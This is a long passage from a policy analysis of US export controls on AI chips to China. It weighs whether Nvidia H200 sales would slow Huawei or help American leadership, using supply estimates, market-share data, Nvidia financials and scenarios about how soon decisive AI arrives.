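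The bill could be weak even if the technology works. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets Commerce choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at short notice so that companies can't prepare for them. Commerce would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. By Epoch AI's count, smugglers had already moved about 466,000 chips to China by the end of 2025, and a requirement for new exports would not help find those.

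The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances were improving. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott backed a group of chip bills on the day of the Nvidia hearing. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a December 8 Bloomberg report that the House's annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

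The Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law, was not among the three chip bills named in that report. It would now mainly give the November policy a firmer legal basis. BIS can currently regulate a rental only through the export or transfer of the chips involved, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's claims about earlier data center deals open to challenge. The act could also cover remote access to chips in American data centers, and it would be harder for a later administration to undo than a BIS rule.

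## Does selling American chips hold back China's own chipmakers?

Selling American chips probably does little to hold back China's chipmakers in the short run, because they can already sell almost every AI chip they make. Shortages of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit their output, and the United States and its allies restrict exports of both separately. Sales could hold Chinese chipmakers back more in the long run, by giving Chinese developers less reason to make Huawei's software work. But Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls existed, and it has turned away American chips that would compete with its own.

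### The argument for sales

Supporters of the sales argue that every Nvidia chip sold in China deprives Huawei of a customer, revenue for research and developers who would otherwise help improve its software. David Sacks made this case as White House AI czar in July 2025. He opposed selling China the newest chips but wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei with older ones (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Speaking about the world market, Sacks said that if America didn't provide the standard, "Huawei surely will", according to Benzinga.

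Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the fullest version of the argument for selling chips to China in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Huang said half the world's AI developers are in China, and that computing platforms are hard to replace once people have built on them. He argued that developers who can't get Nvidia chips will optimize their models for Huawei's. Because many Chinese models are open, people in other countries would then be downloading models that run best on Chinese hardware.

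CNAS (2025) opposes the sales but agrees that CUDA, the programming software Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades, creates "path dependence" that steers investment toward the American ecosystem. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. EconoTimes reports that Huang, in remarks prepared for two House committees in December 2026, warned that the limits could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow.

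The argument that selling American chips to China holds back Chinese chipmakers applies only to finished chips. A government could accept this argument and allow H200 sales to China while still blocking sales of the machines used to make such chips.

### Is Chinese output limited by demand or by supply?

An Nvidia sale costs Huawei a customer only if Huawei has chips to spare. Suppose Chinese companies would buy an amount of compute D this year, Chinese factories can make S, and imports come to M. The Chinese output that imports push out of the market is then:

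**displaced output = M + S − D (or zero, if this is negative)**

During a shortage, imports and domestic supply together fall short of demand (M + S < D), so imports don't displace Chinese chips. If one company cancels its Huawei order, the next company in the queue buys those chips. Imports start to displace Chinese chips only when buyers have all the compute they want, which the controls are meant to prevent. The formula treats all chips as interchangeable, which they aren't, but it shows why it is hard to weaken Huawei by selling American chips to China while also keeping China short of compute.

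Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese chips were in short supply. Buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest ones, and SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, was running near full capacity. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, reports that bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had raised the price of Huawei's Ascend chips by roughly 20 percent within weeks.

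Imports could still reduce Huawei's revenue by bringing prices down. Jordamøn puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion. If H200 sales had reversed the whole 20 percent price increase, Huawei would have lost at most about $2 billion. That is significant for one company but small compared with the $47.5 billion China put into its third national chip fund in 2024.

Huang disputes that there is a shortage. He told Patel that China has plenty of processors and older memory, and that Huawei shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. Patel also asked how Huang could claim both that Chinese buyers would choose Nvidia and that China would do just as well without it. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That is coherent if Huawei can supply everyone, but the waiting lists suggest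 that it can't. Huang also cites China's abundant electricity, which would help it run more chips but not make them.

Buyers might not abandon Huawei even if they could get all the H200s they wanted. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip for late 2026. Nvidia reportedly offered the H200 to Chinese customers for $27,000. Per dollar, the H200 would then provide about 1.5 times as much processing power as the 950DT but roughly a tenth less memory bandwidth. It would therefore compete with Huawei more strongly in training than in inference.

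Chinese companies had reportedly ordered three million Nvidia graphics cards by October, and these orders may provide better evidence. Together the cards could have as much processing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. If Huawei still sells out after they arrive, there is enough unmet demand in China for both.

### Why can't Chinese factories make more?

Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. SMIC instead uses an older kind of machine and prints the smallest features in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold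 advantage through 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields (the share of chips that work) of below 50 percent at SMIC and 90 percent at TSMC for comparable processes. Large chips suffer most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimeters with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the yield of a larger processor is:

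**yield = 0.70^(area / 137)**

This gives a yield of 18 percent for a processor of 665 square millimeters and 35 percent for one of 400. Huawei went from two processors of about 665 square millimeters in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. Real yields may differ, but the formula helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip is weaker than its 2025 one.

Memory is the tightest limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. Washington restricted separate sales of HBM in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how few chips will contain Chinese HBM:

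| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei has also relied on foreign processors. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought them through a shell company. Some of the growth in "Chinese" chips therefore came from getting around the controls, and Huawei can't count on doing so again.

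Limits on finished chips help Huawei by removing a competitor, but limits on chipmaking tools and memory reduce what it can make. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that restricting tools was the most important way to stop China from building a chip industry that could outcompete America's. If he is right, Washington's decision on H200s matters less to Huawei's future than its decisions on tools.

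### How far behind is Huawei?

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chips have about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300. These figures come from data sheets, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower because its software is less mature.

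In a comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations nine months earlier, McGuire reached a similar result by combining the two companies' published plans with assumptions about how many chips they would make.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's compute output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | Under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% to 5% |
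| Epoch AI, chips with Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5% |

The new figures also lower the estimates of how much H200 sales would proportionally increase China's compute. CNAS had expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is more than twice that, partly because Huawei found a way to sell chips without HBM. Selling the full cap of 890,000 H200s would therefore double China's new compute for the year, rather than more than triple it as the think tanks had expected. The sales would leave China with no additional compute only if they eliminated Huawei's entire production.

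Epoch AI expects the reason for the gap to change by 2028. It breaks the gap down into two factors, counting only the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM:

**compute gap = Nvidia's advantage in usable memory × its advantage in compute per gigabyte**

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first factor shrinks because China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly, while the second grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

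Huawei has since announced faster progress. In September 2025 it planned to release the Ascend 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to Caixin Global (2025). A year later it presented an accelerated roadmap. Somala and Bye (2026) say in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's study, that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. The full study uses a fourfold improvement.

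Some of the extra gain comes from designing the chips for calculations with fewer bits, which suits newer models but doesn't make the silicon denser. If every Huawei chip in 2028 were 1.75 times as powerful as Epoch AI assumed, Huawei's output would still be under 2 percent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

In the following years, Huawei plans to stack processors on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It expects to first use this in an Ascend chip in 2030. Epoch AI points out that many of the necessary bonding machines are not under export controls. The tool controls may therefore do less to slow Chinese chipmaking in the 2030s than they do now, unless governments extend them to these machines.

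### What do the market shares show?

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19 percent of the market.

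Most of the Nvidia chips were presumably models too weak to need a license, since H20 sales had ended and almost no H200s had arrived. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in the fall that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's shipment figures don't support this for the first half of the year, but Huawei could have passed Nvidia later or by a different measure.

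Huawei's rising share is weak evidence that the controls helped it grow, because its share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei sells no more. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as it did a year earlier and all other companies' sales, including Huawei's, had been unchanged, Huawei's share would have been about 23 percent instead of 28 percent.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that Chinese chip production has sped up as US controls have tightened. That is true, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, and Nvidia roughly doubled its production in 2025. Huawei grew faster, but from a much smaller base and with many foreign parts.

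### DeepSeek and the software argument

The argument for sales is strongest on software, because developers can improve Huawei's software even while its chips are scarce. DeepSeek's experience shows how much work this takes. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. According to Brookings, DeepSeek later optimized its V4 model to run on Ascend chips.

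Inference is easier than training for a new platform, because it doesn't need thousands of chips to work together for weeks with few failures. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

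Nvidia's CUDA software is good partly because leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei has also added hardware to the Ascend 950 that supports CUDA's way of organizing calculations, which should make it easier to adapt existing CUDA programs. Sales of Nvidia's H200 could slow CANN's improvement by letting developers avoid training AI models on Huawei chips, the task for which CANN most needs testing.

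Patel doubted that this kind of loyalty lasts. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China but Chinese rivals succeeded anyway. Huang replied that changing cars is easy, while changing computing platforms takes a lot of work. He is probably right about small developers, who can't spare engineers for it. But the largest Chinese companies buy most of the chips and have enough engineers to support two platforms. DeepSeek has already done some of that work, and renewed Nvidia sales wouldn't undo it.

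### Did the controls cause China's push for self-reliance?

Beijing's effort to build a chip industry began before the AI chip controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that China has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. The government's 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness, according to Blablová and Rahman. At the time, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

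Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s, without any American export ban to prompt them, Chinese officials kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments so that China UnionPay could develop, even though the American networks were better. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic Chinese transaction until 2024.

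The controls made China's effort to produce its own chips more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had previously preferred Nvidia. Xu said at a 2025 conference that the controls had forced Huawei to build its own supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities now require state-owned data centers to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the 2028 date was not credible for the most advanced chips.

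### What does Beijing's refusal of American chips imply?

Brookings mainly blames the controls for China's refusal of the H20 and H200, arguing that Washington's policy changes made Beijing lose trust in American suppliers. Rasser thinks lasting dependence on American chips was never realistic, given China's long history of industrial policy. Even Sacks concluded that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence, according to Xony's *David Sacks on Nvidia*, a short summary of his remarks.

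Both sides are partly right. Before the controls, Beijing subsidized Chinese chips but let private companies buy from Nvidia. The controls probably turned this slow policy of replacing American chips into an active refusal to buy them. But Beijing wanted to replace American chips in both periods, and more American sales would not have changed that.

A third explanation, from McGuire, is that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. He argues that China was too short of compute to turn any away for other reasons. China later refused the much stronger H200 too, which counts against this, although Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell. A newsletter, *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, instead presents the refusal as a sign of progress and confidence in Chinese chips. China was plausibly confident about the future, but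 the long waits for Huawei's chips show that it couldn't yet replace the chips it was refusing.

Chinese officials apparently agree with Sacks that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and weaken the incentive to adapt software to Chinese hardware. If officials share this view, their refusal of American chips supports the theory that sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers, but it also makes the policy much less likely to work. Officials can allow American chips where Chinese ones aren't good enough and block them elsewhere, as they reportedly did in the summer of 2026 by letting in some H200s for training. That protects most of Huawei's market, though Huawei's training software may improve more slowly as a result.

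### The short run and the long run

Limits on finished chips could slow Chinese AI now but strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. At the low end of its optimistic scenario, Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output will grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to 12 million in 2030, or 3.5-fold a year. If American sales delayed that growth by one year, Huawei would make only about 3.5 million in 2030. That is 8.5 million fewer, almost ten times what a full year of H200 sales at the cap would add.

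Supporters of sales therefore only have to show that Nvidia could slow Huawei down, not stop it, but they have little evidence that sales would do so. Huawei's growth in this scenario depends on how fast CXMT can expand memory production and how well SMIC can manufacture without the best tools. Beijing has strong reasons to fund both regardless of how many H200s China imports. Sales are more likely to delay China's progress in software, where developers' choices matter more than government money.

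Compute also matters less the later it arrives. The full cap of H200s equals nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026 but under 1 percent in 2028. Measured this way, the 8.5 million chips lost to a one-year delay equal about two times one year of H200 sales, rather than ten times. Several years of sales could therefore cancel out the benefit of the delay.

Whether to sell the chips depends partly on when AI will matter most. Patel argued that the next few years are critical, because models that can find serious software flaws are arriving now and American companies need time to prepare defenses. Rasser thinks the controls give the United States and its allies time to extend their lead. Sanders accepts that China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. If all three are right, selling chips gives up a fairly certain advantage now for an uncertain delay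 to China's chipmakers later. Someone who expects AI to develop over decades has more reason to worry that the controls shield Huawei from American competition in China, but would also have to explain why Beijing would leave that market open to American chips for so long.

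## Does selling chips to China help the United States keep its lead?

Supporters of the sales also argue that they strengthen the American side directly, because Chinese customers help pay for Nvidia's research and developers who use American chips help make them the standard in other countries. The research argument is weak, because Nvidia's research budget kept growing quickly while its Chinese business shrank. The argument about standards is more plausible, but it mostly concerns the future, since Huawei was still struggling to export even a few thousand AI chips by the fall of 2026. The value of a future market relative to a lead in computing power today depends on how soon AI becomes capable enough to shift the balance of power between countries.

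### Does Chinese money pay for Nvidia's research?

China provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue before the controls and about a tenth by the year that ended in January 2026.

| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21.5% | $7.3 billion |
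| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

The shares for the last three years come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report that sorts revenue by where customers are headquartered. The 2022 and 2023 shares come from the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* and use billing addresses, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. The early research figures come from Nvidia's income statements, which the filings site Docoh reproduces.

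The first rule had little to do with the drop in fiscal 2023. China's share had already fallen to 23 percent for the nine months to October 30, 2022, according to a quarterly report on the filings site CapEdge, and BIS had issued the rule only three weeks before that period ended. The October 2023 revision had a much larger effect. By early 2024, China's share of data center revenue had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*), in a quarter when Nvidia's total revenue was 265 percent higher than a year earlier.

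Sales of the H20 then revived Nvidia's business in China until the ban of April 2025. Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 21 percent in fiscal 2026, but the company raised its research spending by 43 percent. In the quarter ending in April 2026, after losing nearly all its H20 business, it spent $6.3 billion on research, 58 percent more than a year earlier.

Nvidia might have spent even more on research if it had kept its Chinese customers. If China had kept its 19 percent share of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 and other sales had stayed the same, Nvidia would have taken in about $27 billion more. Nvidia spent 8.6 percent of its revenue on research that year, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. At that rate, the extra sales would have paid for about $2.3 billion of research, an eighth of its research budget.

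But Nvidia was not short of money for research. Its operating profit that year was $130 billion, so it could easily have spent another $2.3 billion if it had seen a good use for it. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia paid shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, more than it spent on research in all of fiscal 2026. Selling the full cap of 890,000 H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $24 billion, about 5 percent of a year's revenue at that quarter's pace.

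Nvidia's product releases didn't slow down either. Blackwell came two years after Hopper, but the company has since moved to a yearly schedule. It began shipping an improved Blackwell in mid-2025 and had shipped Vera Rubin, the next generation, by November 2026. Its main difficulty was getting enough chips made. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. While other customers are waiting, Nvidia can usually sell them the output China doesn't buy.

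The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had few other buyers for it. The company took a $4.5 billion charge after the ban, but that was only about 3 percent of its operating profit for the year.

Chinese revenue would matter more in a slump, when Nvidia might have spare chips and have to cut some research. The company doesn't expect a slump soon. It forecast revenue growth of about 75 percent for fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

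### Are Chinese chips spreading to other countries?

Jensen Huang fears that open Chinese models will spread Huawei's chips abroad. For that to happen, Huawei would need chips to export, foreign buyers would have to accept them, and the models would have to run noticeably worse on Nvidia's hardware than on Huawei's.

An early test came in May 2025, when Malaysian deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced a national AI system that hosted DeepSeek's model inside the country. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that the system ran on a server with eight Huawei Ascend chips and that the companies involved planned to deploy 3,000 high-performance processors by 2026. Teo's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei without explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The US Commerce Department had recently warned that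 using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate export controls, although it later dropped that phrase.

Huawei also looked for customers in the Gulf and Thailand that year. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* reports that potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates showed no interest, while Saudi Arabia seemed more receptive. Huawei was offering only a couple of thousand processors, and not its best ones, because it couldn't make enough 910Cs. By August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year on such efforts without completing a deal, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*.

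That month Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips to the Egyptian government, most of them for training. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) says this would be the first publicly confirmed export of these chips. The Malaysian server may have come earlier, but it was a single machine and the government took back its statement. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) says the whole order is equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia chips. The State Department still hurried to put together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

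Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September and agreed with Egypt's president to expand cooperation on AI, but the big technology deal went to Washington, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was again considering Huawei chips, this time for a $494 million national AI project.

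Foreign governments are interested in Huawei's chips, but Huawei has had few to sell. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid equal only about 0.6 percent of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has also gone from offering its second-best chip to offering its best within a year, so the lack of deals so far is a poor guide to its foreign sales in the 2030s.

In the short run, selling American chips to China could even help Huawei sell more chips abroad. While chips are scarce, H200 sales would probably free only a small part of Huawei's output for export, but that would still be enough to cover many bids the size of Egypt's.

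### Models can spread without the chips

Developers can now build capable models with little American hardware. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5, an open model, in early 2026. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) says that the model relied entirely on Chinese chips, could write code about as well as American products, and was much cheaper to use.

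GLM-5 is evidence that Chinese chips can support a strong model, but not that the model's users will need Chinese chips. Anyone can download an open model and adapt it to other hardware. Most potential users outside China have Nvidia chips, so a Chinese developer that wants foreign users has good reason to keep its models running well on Nvidia chips. Chinese models became popular abroad while Huawei was exporting almost no AI chips. American companies may lose customers to Chinese models, but selling chips to China wouldn't win those customers back.

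The United States can also compete for other countries' data centers without selling chips to China. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that in July 2025 some Trump officials wanted to approve exports to the Gulf quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers. Others feared that the chips would end up benefiting Beijing, and argued that Nvidia's dominance allowed Washington to demand stricter security at foreign data centers. The administration later approved Blackwell exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing those requirements so that other buyers know what to expect.

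American companies could lose more foreign customers to slow licensing than to the limits on China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data center in the United States about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. If delays are similarly expensive elsewhere, a buyer facing a long wait for an American license has a strong reason to consider weaker chips it can get sooner.

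### Does the right policy depend on how soon decisive AI arrives?

Brookings argues that the choice between strict and loose controls depends on how close superintelligence is, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. If it is only a few years away and needs the best chips, a short delay for China could let American companies build it first and give the United States a lasting advantage. If it is far off, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave that market to Chinese suppliers.

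Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman had framed the choice similarly a month earlier. They concluded that if AI is accelerating toward superintelligence, Washington should tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings thought progress had leveled off, so it favored the looser policy Trump had announced.

A short calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability that decisive AI arrives while the compute lead still matters. Let V be the value of the extra lead that the controls would then provide, and M the value of the market position that sales would secure if decisive AI doesn't arrive in that time. Restricting sales is the better choice when pV is greater than (1 − p)M, which happens when:

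**p > M / (V + M)**

If the lead and the market are equally valuable, p has to exceed 50 percent for strict controls to be the better choice. If the lead is worth nine times as much, p only has to exceed 10 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to come soon can therefore still favor strict controls.

For the H200 decision, both V and M are smaller than the public argument suggests. In the simple lag model, selling as many chips as the cap allows would shorten China's lag by about 1.5 months, so V is the value of six weeks of the American lead, not all of it. M is small because Beijing has kept most of the chips out and would probably limit any market share that Nvidia regained.

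Evidence since the Brookings article appeared in February 2026 points against its view that AI had reached a plateau. In April, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they averaged per month in 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Epoch AI found that OpenAI's Codex team completed a growing share of demanding code in 2026, which also points to faster progress.

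The Firefox case shows how a lead of a few months could be valuable even without superintelligence, which neither example proves is near. Firefox's developers fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in one month. By October, a Chinese model did about as well in simulated cyberattacks as one Anthropic had released in June. If that four-month gap is typical, defenders with early access have a short but useful time to repair their software before rivals have a comparable tool.

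### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

Anthropic's paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on May 14, 2026, describes two possible futures without giving either a probability.

In the first scenario, Washington tightens the controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington leaves gaps in the controls or loosens them. Chinese companies use American computing power to stay close to the frontier, and Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries. Anthropic also warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without careful safety testing.

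According to the paper's introduction, China might even overtake the United States in the second scenario. But the scenario itself has Chinese models "only a few months behind" in 2028, which is close to the gap most researchers measured in 2026. The main changes would be how widely China uses and exports its AI, and how powerful AI has become by then.

Licensed chip sales are also only one cause of this outcome. The others are distillation, overseas rental, smuggling, weak limits on chipmaking tools, and the use of American models for research. In the simple lag model, losing smuggled and rented chips would set Chinese developers back by about four months, well over twice the effect of selling them every H200 the cap allows. Washington has already acted on overseas rentals through the November 2026 rule.

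The lead in the first scenario is at the optimistic end of what the lag model allows. Anthropic cites a study that found stronger controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With g = h = 3, that gives a lead of 13 months. If stopping distillation also gave American companies a threefold advantage in methods, the lead would grow to 19 months. But Anthropic expects progress to accelerate, which shortens the lag in the model. With g = 10 and h = 4, the same two advantages give a lead of only about 11 months, although each month would represent more progress.

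A report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank more doubtful about controls, had already judged that even very strict controls could not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead (cited in Fortune, 2025). That upper limit is the same as the lead Anthropic hopes for. The disagreement is largely about whether a lead of one or two years justifies the drawbacks of the controls, which again depends on how much AI will change in that time.

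### Who stands to gain?

Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest in sales. Customers based in China brought it $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, even though H20 sales nearly stopped in April 2025. Nvidia also raises its worry about standards in its annual report, where it tells investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if people run it on competitors' platforms. Companies have legal reasons to describe such risks honestly, so the worry is probably sincere. But some of those competitors are American. If a popular Chinese model ran best on Google's or AMD's chips, the United States would lose much less than Nvidia would.

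Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose cheaper models put pressure on its prices. Chip limits make it harder for these developers to improve their models and serve more customers, and measures against distillation protect Anthropic's products. Like other American developers, Anthropic also needs many AI chips and benefits if suppliers don't divert scarce capacity to China. These interests don't make its forecast wrong, but its estimate of how much China gains from American technology deserves the same caution as Nvidia's account of what America loses by not selling chips there.

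Chinese cloud companies want the chips too. Anthropic quotes an executive at one of these companies, who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the concern that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. Sullivan, who called the H200 decision "nuts", had helped to make the policy he was defending.

These interests also affect what each side means by an American lead. Nvidia means the share of the world's AI that runs on American hardware, which sales to China increase by definition. Anthropic mainly means how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones, which selling chips to Chinese developers tends to reduce. H200 sales could therefore increase the lead as Nvidia defines it while reducing it as Anthropic does.

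## Does easing chip access give Beijing leverage in negotiations?

Easing chip access has given Beijing some leverage, but its main leverage is its control of rare earths and other minerals, which it was using against Washington before any easing. The 2025 deals showed that this pressure could get American export controls lifted or delayed. Only one AI chip decision, allowing H20 sales again, has a documented link to a minerals deal. Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026. Beijing threatened to retaliate but had announced no specific measure by early December.

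### The argument and the reply

Jake Sullivan told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools "should not be up for negotiation". The reasoning behind this view has three steps:

1. Washington trades a security control for something unrelated, such as minerals, and Beijing learns that the control is for sale.
2. Beijing then has a reason to create new pressure, because it can expect a concession for ending it.
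3. Once controls are part of a deal, Beijing can call any new control a breach and demand something in return.

*Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the fullest version of this argument. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to contain China's chip and AI development, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to gain leverage. It argues that the H20 decision blurred this distinction and that Beijing would press for more. It also points out that if Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips whenever Huawei improves, China has an extra reason to support Huawei.

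The counterargument is that chips give Washington leverage too. Fortune (2025) described chips as American leverage and rare earths as Chinese leverage. If Washington refuses ever to trade its controls, it gives up that leverage. The concession can also be small. In the simple lag model, selling every H200 the cap allows would bring Chinese developers about six weeks closer to the American frontier, which might be a fair exchange for the magnets that car factories need.

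Whether such an exchange is fair depends on the starting point. Suppose Beijing cuts off magnets and Washington approves a chip to get them back. Washington is better off than it was during the shortage, but worse off than before it, because it has given up a limit on chips to recover something it already had. The deal may also invite another one. If each deal leads to a further one with probability q, then:

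**expected number of concessions = 1 / (1 − q)**

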